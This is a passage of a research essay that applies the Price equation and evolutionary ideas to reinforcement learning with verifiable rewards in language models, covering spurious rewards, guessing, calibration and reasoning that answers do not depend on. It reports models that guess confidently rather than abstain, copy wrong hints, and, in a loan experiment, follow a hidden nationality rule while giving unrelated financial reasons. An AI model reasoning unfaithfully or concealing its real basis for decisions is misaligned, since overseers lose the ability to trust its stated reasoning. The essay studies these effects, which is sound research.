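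Biologists have argued for years about how useful the Price equation is. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in full generality. This is a fair defence of the equation as a definition, but a definition of selection doesn't explain how a particular change came about, just as the rules of football don't explain how a particular team won. In a related dispute about social behaviour, *The general version of Hamilton's rule* argues that many possible rules are always correct, so correctness alone can't single one out and the rule's terms must also be meaningful.

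The equation can't be used to forecast the next update either, because the covariance may be different by then. Biologists call this *dynamical insufficiency*, which *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* illustrates with changes in songs. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that the equation can be applied repeatedly to project the future of a population with only two types, because the average then determines the whole distribution. Language models have far too many possible completions for that. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism. Their most useful finding for prediction, which doesn't come from the equation, is that a feature's correlation with reward before training usually indicated which way the feature would move.

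Under their broad definition, which follows from the equation, an untargeted trait is a *hitchhiker* if its average covariance with the weights over some stretch of training is not zero. For a trait of the text, this average is the total change in the trait's level divided by the number of updates, so the trait is a hitchhiker if its level differs at all between the start and end of that stretch.

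A hitchhiker in this sense can still help the model reach right answers, and hint-following probably did. The model had to answer within 16 tokens, which left little room for calculation. Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25 per cent of the time, while copying a hint that is right half the time raises that to 50 per cent. Copying therefore *causes* more rewards, and training selects for it in Sober's sense. The results fit this explanation well, because the model didn't learn to copy when the hints were right only 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

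This explanation has two gaps. The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy before training, so we can only assume that the model was guessing. Also, when hints are right only 10 per cent of the time, a guesser could raise its score from 25 to 30 per cent by avoiding the suggested option, but the model showed little sign of learning to do so. With only five points to gain, 100 updates may have been too few.

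A better experiment would vary the model's own ability. Copying raises reward only if the hints are more reliable than the model. A model that solves 80 per cent of the questions unaided should therefore learn to follow hints that are right 90 per cent of the time, but not hints that are right 75 per cent. If it followed both, something besides the gain in reward would have to be responsible for the copying.

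Following *wrong* hints, which never earns a reward, looks more like a by-product. A model that can't work out the answer can't tell wrong hints from right ones, so if it follows hints in general, it follows wrong ones too.

The paper's opening example has the same difficulty. Soubki and colleagues present the widowbird's long tail as correlated with success but not a cause of it. But when Andersson lengthened males' tails, those males gained more nests, which is the evidence that long tails do cause success.

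To separate such cases, researchers have to ask what would have happened if the trait had been different. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the Price equation is just the algebraic rule for the change in a product, and has "no explicit causal meaning" until someone specifies what to hold constant. A researcher could delete the word "wait" from half-finished completions, let the model continue, and compare the share of right answers. An internal feature could be suppressed during the calculation. Soubki and colleagues did not try this with their 15 features, so the five that rose may include some that help the model do arithmetic.

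### Which styles of reasoning survive

A forecast requires the weights in advance. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for an idealised case. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty, scaled by *β*, for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy is then the original model with the probability of every right completion multiplied by *e*^(1/β), and all probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

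Now suppose each completion has a style, such as formal or playful. Let π₀(*s*) be the original probability of style *s* for some problem, and let *μ*(*s*) be the chance that the original model gets the problem right in that style. Adding up the completions in each style gives

$$\pi^*(s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(s)\,\bigl[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\bigr]$$

In a simple example, a model uses a formal style and a playful style with a probability of 50 per cent each. It is right 80 per cent of the time in the formal style and 40 per cent in the playful one. If *β* is 0.5, *e*^(1/β) is about 7.39 and the brackets come to 6.11 and 3.56. The probability of the formal style rises to 63 per cent and that of the playful style falls to 37 per cent, although the reward never depends on style. Oh and colleagues describe this as filtering styles by competence.

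As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the formal style's share approaches two thirds. In that limit, each style has the same share it had among the original model's right answers, so the filter eliminates a style only if that style almost never leads to a right answer.

The formula also doesn't show why a style is associated with right answers. In the model Oh and colleagues use, style influences the reasoning, so a competent style is selected for. But a style that tended to appear alongside good reasoning without helping it would have the same *μ* and gain the same share.

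Their own experiment offers modest support. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tested how consistently it stayed in an assigned character, such as a carpenter or a teacher, with two other language models as judges. After ordinary RLVR, the consistency score fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, while the average over five role-playing measures rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. When they instead trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, consistency fell much further, to 2.53, so loss of character is hardly specific to RLVR.

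The score rose to 3.41 when RLVR was run with a randomly chosen character in each prompt, although the reward still depended only on the answer. The character changes which styles the model produces, so the reward filters a different mixture of styles. A designer can therefore change an unrewarded trait by changing only the prompts.

This kind of forecast fails in the hint experiment. The formula describes the best policy for each prompt separately. Copying a wrong hint is never right, so with a small penalty the best policy would almost never do it. But the trained models copied nearly every wrong hint, because they could not solve the questions and could not adjust their answer to one prompt without affecting the others.

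### Where the comparison with evolution holds and fails

The mathematical resemblance is genuine. In his 2025 paper, Frank starts from the Price equation and writes natural selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf+b+\xi$$

Here *θ* lists the quantities that change, *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each of them, and *M* is a matrix that determines how far a given slope moves them. The term *b* covers other systematic influences, such as momentum from earlier updates, and *ξ* is random noise. If *θ* lists average traits, *M* is the traits' covariance matrix and *f* is the selection gradient, then the first part is the breeder's equation. If *θ* lists a network's parameters and *M* is a step size, the first part is gradient ascent, the basic method for training networks.

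Frank points out that nature sets *M* in a population, while programmers choose it in an algorithm. The contents of *θ* can also differ. In a breeder's equation, *θ* can list the traits themselves, such as height and grain weight, and *M* then contains their covariances. In a network, *θ* lists parameters, and nobody can tell from a parameter which habits it affects. The shared form therefore doesn't show which habits will change together. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, as plant scientists did to learn that the wheat dwarfing gene affects nitrogen use.

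Even the resemblance between the equations is exact only for some kinds of update. In the *replicator equation*, a standard model of selection, each type's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO with an error-free check produces "pure selection" of roughly this kind. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent doesn't quite give the replicator equation. The exact equation comes from the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of an update by its effect on the probabilities instead of on the parameters.

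The difference matters for rare habits. Suppose one type of completion always earns a reward and the other never does. Under the replicator equation, the successful type grows about twice as fast, relative to its size, at a probability of 1 per cent as at 50 per cent. Under ordinary gradient ascent on a table of probabilities, its relative growth rate at 1 per cent is less than a tenth of the rate at 50 per cent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises this ratio to about two fifths. Both training methods therefore give an advantage to successful habits that are already common.

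A bigger difference from biology is that a model's completions share weights. Training that makes one completion more probable also changes the parameters behind every other completion, whereas a long-legged wolf that raises more cubs does not change the legs of other wolves. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how a small update on prompt *x* changes the first token of the response to another prompt, *x′*. Its key factor, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much the same parameters influence the outputs for both prompts. If the kernel is zero, training on *x* does not affect the response to *x′*.

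This factor was zero by construction in the table of 512 prompts, and each update changed only the prompts in the current batch. The table can therefore show hitchhiking within a prompt but not the spread of a habit from mathematics to medicine.

The word "selection" also fits this kind of spread poorly. Researchers can evaluate the Price equation on any prompts, including medical questions that training never used. If the model now guesses more often on them, the new guesses have weights above 1 and the change appears in the selection term, even though nobody sampled or rewarded those guesses during training. A completion's weight may reflect only what happened to other completions, whereas an individual's weight in a natural population counts its own offspring.

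Training on a prompt can even change the ratio between completions of that prompt that were never sampled. Suppose three completions have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and the rarest one is sampled and penalised. In a population with the same proportions, if the rarest type left fewer offspring, the other two would keep their ratio of ten to one. But one gradient step of size 1 on a table of probabilities changes the three to about 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 per cent. The middle completion loses more than half its probability, although it was never sampled. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole completions.

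The practical importance of squeezing is uncertain. Squeezing could help explain why RLVR tends to make a model's responses less varied, but Jin and colleagues traced most of the loss of variety to tokens that training had reinforced, not to those it had penalised.

Training also has no recombination, so chance associations between habits don't fade at a predictable rate. Random sampling sometimes produces a completion with only one of two associated habits, but how often this happens depends on the model, and training may make it rarer.

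Finally, designers can intervene far more freely than breeders. They can return to an earlier version of the model, freeze some of its layers, or rewrite the reward during training. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a completion shows an unwanted trait. This could also help show what kind of trait it is. In the table of prompts, penalizing the trait should lower the model's score only slightly, since many good actions lack the trait. In the runs where hints were right half the time, a successful penalty on copying should move the score back towards what the model can achieve on its own.

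## Inheritance, chance and hidden reward as rival explanations

If a model guesses more or writes more code after RLVR than before, the change may be a by-product of selection for right answers, but there are three other possible explanations. The habit may have been common before RLVR began. It may have grown by chance or through a quirk of the update rule, rather than through selection for right answers. Or the check may have rewarded it all along, though nobody intended this.

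### What the model already had

RLVR can only reinforce what a model samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this limit by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5 per cent of samples before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5 per cent to only 10 per cent. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in testing, and learned it from rewards only when the researchers first trained it on examples until it produced the quotation 43 per cent of the time.

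With partial credit, however, reinforcement learning can build up behaviour that a model rarely showed. When the reward depended on how close the text came to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 per cent. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 4 to 10 per cent when only the right answer counted, but to 92 per cent when a language model also gave credit for five steps toward the solution. The partial credit rewarded those steps directly, so they were not side effects.

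Researchers disagree about how far ordinary RLVR takes a model beyond its original abilities. Much of the dispute concerns *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent afterwards. The gap is 55 points with one attempt, but it almost disappears with 64, because the original model then succeeds 96 per cent of the time. According to Clay and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models and inferred that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample.

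Tu and colleagues add that published comparisons often give the trained model more attempts than the original, or average its scores differently. When they retested two models under standardised conditions, the scores on a 2024 competition exam differed from the reported ones by 7.9 and 6.1 points.

However, a large *k* also overstates the original model's ability. The answers in that exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if its working is also valid, and Tu and colleagues report that RLVR's gains often look larger by this measure. Tu and colleagues also cite longer training runs in which models found solutions that the original model did not produce even with many samples. The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly amplifies abilities the original model already has,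 with some exceptions.

The first step is easier for a side effect, because an investigator can measure how common the habit was in the original model on the same prompts. This shows whether the model inherited the habit, but not why the habit then became more common.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly poor rewards. The model initially scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score was higher after 300 steps with any of the rewards.

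| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The share of the model's responses containing Python code rose from 65 per cent before training to 95.6 per cent after training with random rewards. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote a program and then predicted the output. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without it 28 per cent. (A table in the paper gives 35 per cent for the second figure, but only 28 fits the overall score.)

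Code helps this model. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, the score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. This is the same kind of test as gluing feathers onto a widowbird's tail. If the researchers had used only accurate rewards, they could reasonably have concluded that training selected for code because code led to right answers. But code also became more common under random rewards, which can't select a method for its usefulness.

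Rewards given for format, for incorrect answers or at random, however, did little for most Llama models (from Meta) and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI), or made them worse. Forcing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use Python cut its score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, wrote code in 92 per cent of its responses but did better without it. When training changed how it solved problems, it wrote less code, and 94 per cent of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to words.

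Code can't be the whole explanation even for the mathematics model. If answers with code and answers in words had kept their original success rates, the rise in code use to 95.6 per cent would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. When the researchers rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before.

### Disputed causes

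GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so assigning rewards by coin toss gives every completion an expected advantage of zero. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too, so something other than the reward must determine the direction in which the model changes.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was *clipping*, which limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability. The limit is usually a fifth of the token's current probability, so a token at 5 per cent reaches the upper limit at 6 per cent. A token at 85 per cent can never reach it, because its upper limit would be 102 per cent. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones, and could push a model toward whatever it already does most. Without clipping, the rise in code disappeared and random rewards brought no reliable improvement.

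*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. The model's scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from R1's outputs. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and performance collapsed.

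Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They put the expected damage at *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* when *n* of *G* completions are right. In a group of 16, this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right, because the formula measures the useful signal that accurate rewards would have supplied. They add that rewarding wrong answers accounts for a smaller share of the damage in stronger models. But less damage doesn't explain an improvement of 11 points.

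Alternatively, the test problems may have been in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. The team then generated new arithmetic problems, and only accurate rewards steadily improved performance on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers.

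Wu and colleagues also noticed that the original model did much better without the standard chat format, so part of its apparent improvement after training came from adjusting to the prompt format.

Leaked answers can't explain every case, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its early training. For the version saved at the end of the main stage of pretraining, accurate rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. After a little further training on more selective, task-focused text, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59 and 77.5 per cent.

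The team then trained both versions on identical saved completions with identical coin tosses. The later version gained 13.7 points to the earlier version's 2.9 on one version's completions, and 4.5 to 0.6 on the other's, so the difference must lie in the model being trained. The gains also depended on the prompt. A version that started at 20.5 per cent reached as much as 68.5 when the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. When they removed the instruction too, its score never rose above 23.

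*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies differed in their models, prompts and clipping. Clipping, leaked answers and unused ability may all contribute. In each explanation, random rewards draw out something the model already had.

### Random rewards as a control

Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of the completion carries no information about whether the answer is right. A random-reward run uses the same prompts, sampling and update rule as ordinary RLVR but does not select for right answers, so it is a natural control, much as drift is for biologists trying to detect selection.

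One random-reward run isn't enough, because chance moves each run differently, as it did Buri's populations of flies. The spread between several such runs shows how far a habit can move by chance. If the average moves too, the update rule or the original model must be causing the shift. Only the difference between the accurate-reward runs and the random-reward runs is evidence of selection for right answers.

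Code use rose during training with random rewards, so its early rise with accurate rewards is weak evidence of selection. With accurate rewards, code use later fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. It did not fall this way with random rewards, so selection is the more likely cause of the fall.

A coin toss is an imperfect control. It gives all eight completions in a group the same reward in only one group in 128 on average, whereas accurate rewards do so whenever a problem is too easy or too hard. The random run therefore trains the model on many problems that have no effect in the real run. Shuffling the real rewards among the completions in each group would be a closer control, because it would keep the number of rewards for each problem the same and remove only their connection with right answers.

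Controls are just as necessary when a model gets worse. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed. Because the two sets differed in both size and subject, we can't tell which difference mattered. But the experiment does show that a model can lose one ability without gaining another.

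Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, first trained language models without rewards. They gave every completion an advantage of 1, so each update made the model more likely to repeat whatever it had just sampled. Six models' average scores on six mathematics tests rose by 2.4 to 12.9 points. When the researchers then introduced accurate rewards, the models finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received rewards throughout. Xiong and colleagues compare this to rats that explore a maze without food and later find food there unusually quickly.

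Drift is a closer comparison for the unrewarded stage, because the model copies a random sample of its own behaviour. But drift has no preferred direction, so six improvements out of six need another explanation. The paper reports the best average scores, which seems to mean that the researchers chose the point in each run where the model did best, and so selected for right answers themselves.

The starting scores also look too low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained the most, rose from 18.6 to 26.8 per cent on MATH-500 without rewards. Shao and colleagues measured 36.8 per cent for the same model before any training. Much of its gain may have come from overcoming a prompt that didn't suit it.

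### Rewards that favour guessing

The remaining possibility is that the reward favours a habit nobody meant to encourage. The clearest example is guessing, which pays at any chance of success when a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. If a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. It then pays only if

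$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is above 75 per cent. A penalty of one third sets the threshold at 25 per cent, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average.

The same thing happens within a GRPO group. Suppose four of eight completions guess among four options, one of them correctly, and the other four decline to answer. Without a penalty, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven completions get −0.38 each. The four guesses average +0.38, so training favors guessing over declining. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the averages reverse to −0.38 for guessing and +0.38 for declining.

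Without a penalty for wrong guesses, a group in which every guess is wrong provides no training signal, so training selects for guessing only on questions where guesses sometimes succeed. If the model also starts guessing on questions far beyond its ability, that behavior must have spread from easier questions.

Tu and colleagues compared how often models left factual questions unanswered. They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. They calculated accuracy and calibration only on questions that all the compared models attempted, and the number of questions differs between model families.

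| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, imitation of R1 | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B, imitation of R1 | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
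| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

All the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered. Models that only imitated R1's responses changed just as much, so the drop doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. But R1 itself learned through RLVR, so the imitating models may have copied a habit that RLVR had reinforced. Responses without a recognisable answer also count as unanswered, so some of the drop may reflect tidier formatting.

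Calibration, by contrast, got worse in the 14B models but improved considerably from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. R1's training also included other stages, so RLVR may not have caused the improvement. Still, a model can evidently become better calibrated while answering more questions.

Refusing a harmful request is another way of not answering, but RLVR did not erode it in tests by Cho, Song and colleagues (2025). *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports results on five sets of harmful prompts, with another model scoring the responses from 0 (safe) to 4. The average score changed by −0.02 after RLVR on mathematics or code, compared with a rise of 0.83 after training to imitate worked solutions.

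Although RLVR did little harm on average, the team's own 32B model became more harmful on the largest set, where its score rose from 1.09 to 1.35. The mathematics models had little safety to lose, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored 2.90 on that set before RLVR. Only two models, both 32B, were trained by imitation, so the comparison between methods is less secure than the finding about RLVR's average effect.

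Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the change in safety. It depends on the covariance between a response's safety and the weight that training gives the response. This covariance is zero if safety and success are independent. Like the formula for styles of reasoning, the limit treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on responses to another. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

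Developers who dislike guessing can penalise wrong answers, or they can reward calibration directly. Suppose the model states a probability *q* that its answer is right, and the reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The expected reward is highest when *q*, the model's stated confidence, equals *p*, its chance of being correct, and the reward is then *p*². For a given accuracy, the model therefore gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly, and it gets more by becoming more accurate. However, honesty learned on the training questions may not carry over to other subjects, and neither may a habit of guessing.

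## Reasoning text that the answer does not need

GRPO reinforces all the reasoning in a successful completion, including any parts the answer didn't depend on. Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that trained models therefore write a lot of text that doesn't help them.

The argument works best for tasks that a model can learn to answer without writing anything first. Early in training, the model may do better when it works through the problem in writing, so training reinforces that writing. Training also makes the model more likely to answer correctly straight from the question, until it earns as much reward without the working as with it. From then on, training neither favours nor penalises the working, and the model keeps writing it. Other text may never have helped, and may have become common only because it appeared alongside right answers.

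Biddulph calls all such text vestigial. A biologist would use that word only for text that once helped, and would call the rest a by-product.

### The loan officer

Biddulph's main example is an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025). Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer. Each invented applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject". Most of the reward depended on a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and then followed it for 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applicants.

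The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9 per cent of responses, compared with 42.8 per cent before training, and usually only while repeating the applicant's details. Its stated reasons were financial and inconsistent. In one test, the researchers described the same 65-year-old administrator, whose expenses were $1,090 above income, first as Canadian and then as American. The model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

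Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without writing any reasoning. The model followed the rule 73.6 per cent of the time under the original instructions, and 81.3 per cent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial. On this view, the model followed the rule less often without reasoning only because it had always written its reasoning first during training, which made the new input unfamiliar.

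Half the applicants were Canadian, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. If each answer is either learned or a random guess, a score of 73.6 per cent means that 47 per cent of the answers are learned, and a score of 81.3 per cent means that 63 per cent are. Without its reasoning, the model therefore loses roughly a third to a half of what it had learned, a large effect for text that the answer supposedly does not need.

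Unfamiliar input probably explains some of the loss, because changing the instructions alone recovered 7.7 points. But another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests a different cause, which is that the model tends to follow the reasoning when it disagrees with the prompt. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning as it was, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. That fell to 75 per cent when the model could add to the reasoning first, and to about 37 per cent when it had to rewrite the second half.

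The model apparently uses nationality to set the tone of its reasoning, then bases its recommendation on that tone. One commenter compared the text to a cache, a stored copy of an earlier decision, and expected the model to stop relying on it after longer training. Biddulph accepts that a model might record a decision this way, but regards this as internal reasoning "with extra steps". Biddulph may be right about where the model makes the decision, but deleting the text still removes information that the model uses, and this could lower accuracy even on familiar input.

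The switched prompts were unfamiliar too, since nationality and reasoning had never conflicted in training. A cleaner test would keep the usual format but replace the reasoning with a neutral summary of the applicant. If accuracy stayed near 99.5 per cent, that would mean the model needs only the familiar format, whereas a fall to about 80 per cent would mean it needs the verdict that the reasoning implies.

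### Which reasons training reinforced

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on other factors, such as gender, education or net income. Before training, they measured how the model's use of the relevant factor in its reasoning correlated with answering correctly. Training tended to make the model use the factor more often where the correlation was positive and less often where it was negative. Most of the changes were modest.

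Net income shows why the early correlation matters. A model that reasons sensibly about income is already right if the rule is to approve people who earn more than they spend, but wrong if the rule is the reverse. Suppose that under the reversed rule, four of eight completions reason from income and are all wrong, while the other four ignore income and two are right by luck. The two right completions get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. The average advantage is therefore +0.58 for completions that ignore income and −0.58 for those that use it, so training discourages talk of income before the model has learned the rule. Once the model knows the rule, it gives the right answer whether or not it discusses income, so nothing brings back the discarded reasoning.

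The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked mostly followed the same pattern. But a correlation can't predict how training will change reasoning that never occurs. The loan model hardly ever cited nationality as a reason before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce.

The measurements are rough because another language model judged each response separately. Under the reversed income rule, the trained model's responses often described a surplus as too small to help and a deficit as too small to matter. The judge counted both as using income and could not detect that the model was applying opposite standards.

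### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Few tasks are as simple as the loan rule. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML, 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained models separately on each of 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, including letter counting, small sudokus and geometry. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, and they repeated the work with two other Qwen models and a Llama model.

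Their first measure is the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after each of its *T* tokens and make the model answer. Let *pₖ* be the probability of the model's original answer after *k* tokens, and *p_T* its probability after the full reasoning. Then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are (here, giving that answer or not). If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is close to zero.

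The other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), uses a second model as an outside reader. This model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning, with any explicit statement of the answer removed. It does this once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer both times.

Cutting reasoning short also gives the model unfamiliar input, as in the loan experiment. Unfamiliar input would normally disturb the answer and so *raise* CIR. A value near zero is therefore good evidence that the model didn't need the text.

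During RLVR, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of them. Yu and colleagues then trained new models to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the reasoning models. Where at least one measure had ended higher, the reasoning models scored 18 points higher. This comparison is the strongest evidence that some reasoning is unnecessary, because the models that answered directly had been trained to do so.

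RLVR doesn't always produce this result. On the hardest competition problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they took eight kinds of puzzle with CIR and SR near zero and, before RLVR, trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers. After RLVR, models that had seen 64 or 512 examples reached a CIR of about 0.4, against 0.05 for models that had seen none. SR rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets of examples. Good reasoning did help on these puzzles, but the original model rarely produced any,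 so RLVR had little to reinforce.

The second remedy added CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same. SR also improved under a stricter version of the measure, which removed paraphrases of the question from the reasoning as well. This remedy made answers depend more on the reasoning text but did not achieve the harder goal of making the text improve the answers, whereas imitation achieved both.

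### Right answers from invalid steps

A model may depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. Natural language makes this hard to study, because readers can disagree about whether a step is valid. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm, A*, took to solve it. A program replayed the records that the models wrote and rejected any that contained an illegal step or didn't lead to the path the model gave.

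The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding only the answer. One model had been trained on cave-like mazes, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent. Among its right answers, the share with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Across all the mazes, right answers with valid records fell from about 46 to 39 per cent, while right answers with invalid records rose from 11 to 50 per cent.

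Wen and colleagues' condition for sound reasoning to become more common is that it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. That condition presumably failed here. Another model, which had learned on mazes without loops, improved in accuracy from 79.9 to 89.6 per cent, while validity stayed at about 97 to 98 per cent. The validity test is also strict, since one illegal step invalidates a record that may be thousands of tokens long.

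Text can help a model greatly even when its apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on invalid records, made by shuffling the records between mazes so that each described the search of a different maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained on the shuffled records was right 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for one trained on the proper records and only 10 per cent for one trained without records. The records may let the network do extra computation, but the experiment doesn't show what that computation is.

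### Text that people can't read

Some reasoning has no apparent meaning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's o3 that includes the words "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

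When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This is the best evidence that illegible text helps the model reach its answer. However, the cut also removes any later legible steps and leaves the model to answer from unfamiliar input. Cutting legible reasoning at the same point would show how much of the loss comes from these two effects.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different things.

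| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Vestige: the text once helped | Removing it hurts early in training but not at the end |
| By-product: the text only accompanied good reasoning | Removing it never hurts much |
| Drift: nothing keeps the wording close to ordinary language | Wording differs between runs, and plain language would work as well |
| Private vocabulary: the odd words work better | Removing them, or requiring plain language, lowers accuracy |
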